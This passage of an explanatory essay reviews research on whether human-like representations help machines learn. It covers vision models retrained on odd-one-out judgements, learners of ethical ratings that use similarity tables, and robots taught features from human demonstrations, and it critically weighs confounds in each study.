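The models with middling human-likeness did worst, as predicted, but perhaps not for the reason the theory gives. If a model grouped things in a way unrelated to ours, about half of the teacher's answers would be false under its grouping, which is the worst case. A model would benefit from being unlike us only if it grouped things in nearly the opposite way, which seems unlikely for one trained to recognise everyday objects. Sucholutsky and Griffiths mention that the BEiT family of models combined very low human-likeness with good learning from few examples, but BEiT's training may account for both.

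The same doubt applies to the most human-like models, because training on a larger collection of pictures tended to make models both more human-like and better at learning from few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths corrected for each model's accuracy on a standard test, but models of equal accuracy can still differ in many ways. They concluded that human-likeness is often "a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for these abilities. The success of the least human-like models supports the claim that human-likeness isn't necessary, whatever explains that success, but comparing existing models can't show that human-likeness is sufficient.

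### Retraining vision models on human judgements

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) changed the representations of existing models. They had found that vision models often group close relatives such as dog breeds sensibly, but do badly with broad categories. One model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because the photographs had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

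The researchers had 4.7 million human choices in the odd-one-out game, but these covered only 1,854 pictures. They therefore used the choices to build a teacher model, which could then judge as many pictures as they liked:

1. They took SigLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, and fitted a linear transformation of its representation. The transformation made SigLIP's similarities predict people's choices and how uncertain people were about them.
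2. This adjusted model, the teacher, sorted more than a million photographs into broad groups. The researchers drew ten million sets of three, with two photographs from one group and one from another.
3. For each set, the teacher gave the probability that each pair was the most alike.
4. The researchers trained other vision models, the students, to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from what they had learned before.

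The teacher's probability for a pair is proportional to exp(similarity). Suppose the teacher scores a lizard and a dog at 2, the lizard and a fern at 1, and the dog and the fern at 0. The probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%. A student that gives the lizard and the fern the highest probability has to move the lizard closer to the dog.

The first step raised SigLIP's agreement with people from 44% to 62%. Guessing would give 33%, and people disagree with each other so often that no model could get much above 67%. In a new test on broad categories, the student models' agreement with the majority of human participants rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. A single participant agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time.

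The student models then learned new categories from one labelled picture per category. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and picture collection, and one model became 2.7 times as accurate at telling pets apart. Every retrained model also improved on all four tests of distribution shift, as when a model learns "dog" from spaniels and terriers and then has to recognise a husky. Google DeepMind (2025), where most of the team worked, described the work as a way to improve models' robustness and ability to generalise when it announced the journal version in *Nature*.

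This is better evidence than the comparison of 491 models, because it compares each model with an earlier version of itself. But the retraining both made the students more human-like and let them learn from a stronger model that had been trained on millions of captioned pictures.

Muttenthaler and colleagues controlled for this by training students on SigLIP without the adjustment to human judgements. One student's agreement with people rose from 35% to 47% with the unadjusted teacher and to 60% with the adjusted one, so about half of its gain came from copying a better model. The gains in learning and robustness above compare students before and after the full procedure, so they may also come partly from copying a better model. Isolating the effect of the human judgements requires comparing students of the two teachers on the same tasks.

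Another useful control would be a teacher with a well-organised scheme that people don't naturally use, such as grouping animals strictly by descent. If its students improved as much, the benefit would come from having broad categories at all, and it would matter less whose categories they were.

The tests also favour human-like grouping, because every correct answer is a name that people gave to a category. With those reservations, the experiment supports weak versions of the second and third claims, about new situations and few demonstrations. Human-like representations seem to help a model recognise unfamiliar examples and learn from few labels, but they don't seem to be required, because the original models could do the same tasks, though less well.

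The experiment also bears, less directly, on the fourth claim, which is about errors people would find serious. On photographs that most models but few people misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points, a 1.6-fold improvement for one model. That gain takes accuracy from about 16% to about 25%, so a model can become much more human-like and still misclassify about three out of four of these photographs.

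The measurements taken before retraining are another reason to doubt the theory behind the U-shape. On one set of pictures, the correlation between the seven students' similarities and people's ranged from 0.04 to 0.49. The least human-like students therefore grouped things in a way that was nearly unrelated to people's groupings, not opposite to them. If the 491 models were like these students, something else must explain why the least human-like models did well.

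### Learning what people consider ethical

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether human-like representations help a machine learn which actions people consider ethical. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as paying for a cup of coffee or stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, and asked 20 people to rate how ethical each action was from 0 to 100.

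The learner starts without knowing the human ratings. On each turn it chooses one of several actions and receives a score close to that action's average rating. It has a fixed table of how similar any two actions are. If it gets a low score for stealing the quarter, it expects low scores for actions the table lists as similar. The researchers could give the same learner different tables, so this part of the work is a true intervention. However, the learner gets scores for its own actions and never sees anyone demonstrate the right ones.

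In a first set of over 2,300 simulations, the researchers invented the ethical scores, from −3 to 3, and calculated the similarity of two actions as

6 − |difference between their scores|.

They then replaced some of the scores behind the table with random ones. Learners with more accurate tables needed fewer turns to learn (rank correlations of −0.61 to −0.74, depending on the learning method) and chose fewer immoral actions (−0.70 to −0.80). But an accurate table of this kind already contains much of what the learner has to find out, because it lists two actions as most similar exactly when their scores are equal. The simulations show that misleading hints slow learning, and they would show this even if the scores had nothing to do with ethics.

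The researchers next collected real similarity ratings from 200 people for all 1,225 pairs of actions. The learner that used the table of these human ratings outperformed learners that used tables from language models. Among the language models' tables, human-likeness was only weakly related to the learner's success, with a rank correlation of 0.24 for average score and −0.31 for the number of immoral choices. When the researchers gradually scrambled the human table, the correlations were 0.89 and −0.89. Damaging a human table therefore reliably makes the learner worse, but the human-likeness of a ready-made table is a fairly weak predictor of how well it will work.

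Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) extended the experiment in the final version of the paper. The learner made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, then 1,000 among the other 25 without further feedback. They also added nine other qualities that people rated, such as fairness and honesty. As a check, they built a table in which descriptions count as similar if they are about equally long, and they also tried rewarding the learner for choosing long descriptions. The table below gives the number of choices that scored under 50.

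| What earns a high score | Similarity table | While learning | Among new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being ethical | Human | 38 | 18 |
| Being ethical | Text length | 594 | 438 |
| Being long | Human | 72 | 476 |
| Being long | Text length | 31 | 531 |

The human table is much better for learning ethics than the table of text lengths, but text length is a weak baseline, so the comparison between language models is more informative. In that comparison, a table's human-likeness for ethics now had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the average score among new actions and −0.69 with the number of bad choices. This is the paper's best evidence for the second claim. A more human-like sense of similarity considerably helps a learner judge actions nobody has scored for it.

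The results for harm during learning are less clear. For ethics, compassion, integrity and loyalty, learners with more human-like tables made slightly more bad choices while they were learning. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad choices had scores just under 50, while choices with scores near 0 became much rarer. Suppose one learner makes 40 choices that people rate at 48, and another makes 10 that they rate at 3. The first makes more bad choices, but most people would prefer it. The drop in very low-scoring choices supports the idea that human-like representations help a learner avoid serious errors, although none of the 50 actions comes close to a catastrophe.

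Wynn and colleagues also moved each language model's table step by step towards the human one, and the learner improved with every model. This directly changed how human-like the tables were, but each step also added people's knowledge about these particular actions. Moving the tables towards another accurate source of knowledge about the actions might also have helped.

### "Necessary" or "facilitates"

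The first version of the paper called representational alignment a "necessary condition" for value alignment (getting a machine to act in line with human values). The second version said it "facilitates" value alignment, and the final version said it supports the learning of human values.

The data fit the later wording, because some learners succeeded without being very human-like. Wynn and colleagues report that the learner using the table from GPT-3.5 did well, even though that table correlated with the human one at only 0.15.

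In another test, nine language models read the descriptions and chose actions directly, without a separate similarity table. According to Wynn and colleagues, most averaged fewer than one immoral choice, and the worst averaged about three. Three of the models were versions of GPT-4, whose similarity ratings correlated with people's at only 0.30 to 0.40. The test shows that a system can choose ethical actions even when its similarity judgements match ours only moderately. However, developers had probably already trained the models to follow human preferences, so the test doesn't show how they would learn ethics from scratch.

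The table in the simulations suggests why. For this task, an ideal table would list two actions as similar exactly when people consider them equally ethical. It might list asking a police officer for directions as similar to wearing a scary costume to a costume party. Hardly anyone would call those actions alike, but a learner with this table would learn the ratings faster than one with the human table.

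A learner could even learn each action's score separately, without a table. In the simulations, this worked better than using a table that was very different from the true one. But the learner would have to steal the quarter to find out that stealing it is wrong, and would have to try every other bad action too. That may be acceptable with 50 mild actions, but if some actions are disastrous, the learner needs a way to predict their scores without trying them. A human sense of similarity is one way, and the test with language models suggests that previous training on human preferences is another.

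### Robots that ask what matters

Engineers have also tested the idea on robots that learn from a person's movements. The robot described earlier, which carried coffee over its owner's laptop, could detect that its features didn't explain her corrections, but it couldn't learn the missing feature. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Andreea Bobu and colleagues had people teach the features before the task.

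Suppose the robot doesn't know that the angle of a cup matters. The person takes hold of the arm with the cup tipped on its side and slowly turns it upright. The robot assumes that the missing feature, in this case tilt, gets weaker throughout the movement, so each position should have more of it than every later position. If the robot records 20 positions, one movement gives it

20 × 19 / 2 = 190

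comparisons, and ten such movements give it 1,900. It trains a small network on these comparisons, and the network can then estimate the tilt in positions nobody has shown it.

Now that the robot has a feature for tilt, the demonstrations of the task only have to show how much the person cares about tilt compared with, say, the length of the path. The robot can also reuse the feature in its next task, such as carrying soup.

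Bobu and colleagues compared this with a form of inverse reinforcement learning that had to learn the features and their importance together, from demonstrations alone. Teaching the features separately required less data from people, and what the robot learned generalised better. They found this with a real robot arm and in a simulated study with users.

This supports a weak version of the third claim, about learning from few demonstrations, and the task is much closer to copying a skill than labelling pictures is. As with the vision models, though, people supplied extra information as well as a particular way of dividing up the world. The robot also doesn't have to be human-like in general for this to work, since its network may encode tilt in a way its owner would not recognise.

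The method suits some tacit knowledge because the person doesn't have to describe the feature in words, but she has to know it well enough to vary it on purpose. A surgeon who can't tell which sensations guide her hand couldn't teach them this way.

*SIRL* (Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes a later method that requires less of people. They watch three robot movements and say which two are most alike, much as in the odd-one-out game, and they can do this without knowing which features they are responding to. The robot then looks for features that would explain their answers. Bobu and colleagues found that these features were "far from perfect" but generalised better than those the robot learned with the other methods they tried.

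Sunayana Rane and colleagues (2023) made a stronger argument in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They pointed out that people act on their own view of a situation, so a machine that doesn't model this view can infer the wrong goals. For example, a visitor may walk round a building to reach the café because she mistakes a glass door for a window. A robot that models her as knowing about the door will wrongly infer that she prefers the longer route. They proposed that the machine should infer a person's concepts and goals together.

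The robot can meet Rane's "prerequisite" without adopting the visitor's concepts. It can treat those concepts as facts about her, as the anthropologist does with the unclean foods, and then tell her about the door.

### When human-like grouping gets in the way

The experiment with text lengths is a simple case in which the human table made learning worse. While learning to choose long descriptions, the learner with the human table made more than twice as many bad choices as the one that grouped descriptions by length, because people's sense of how alike two actions are has almost nothing to do with how many letters it takes to describe them. The human table did slightly better on new descriptions, but Wynn and colleagues attribute this to how they happened to divide the 50 actions. In further runs, the length table was usually as good or better.

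Even for recognising pictures, the most human-like representation isn't always the most useful. In earlier work, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared two ways of adjusting a vision model to people's choices. One fitted the choices as closely as possible, while the other also preserved which pictures were close neighbours in the original model. The first was slightly more human-like but did worse on practical tasks, presumably because it lost some of the fine distinctions the model had already learned. The newer method addresses the same problem with a penalty that keeps the student models close to what they had learned before.

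Sucholutsky and Griffiths expect human representations to be a poor guide to problems such as protein folding and drug design, where people have little useful intuition about what resembles what. This is less of a problem for learning from demonstrations, since someone has to be good enough at a task to demonstrate it. But a demonstrator's skill may depend on her instruments or training, and may have little to do with the everyday sense of similarity that these experiments measured. A radiologist, for example, would group lung X-rays quite differently from someone with no medical training.

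All these similarity measures average over many people, which raises the question of which people a machine should resemble. Wynn and colleagues found that human-like tables did not help learners predict how difficult people would find new actions. They suspect this is because difficulty depends so much on the individual. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that representations may differ between people and cultures, and that human judgements contain mistakes and contradictions that a machine should not copy. If the people who provide the judgements share a prejudice about which groups of people are alike, a machine trained on their answers may learn it too.
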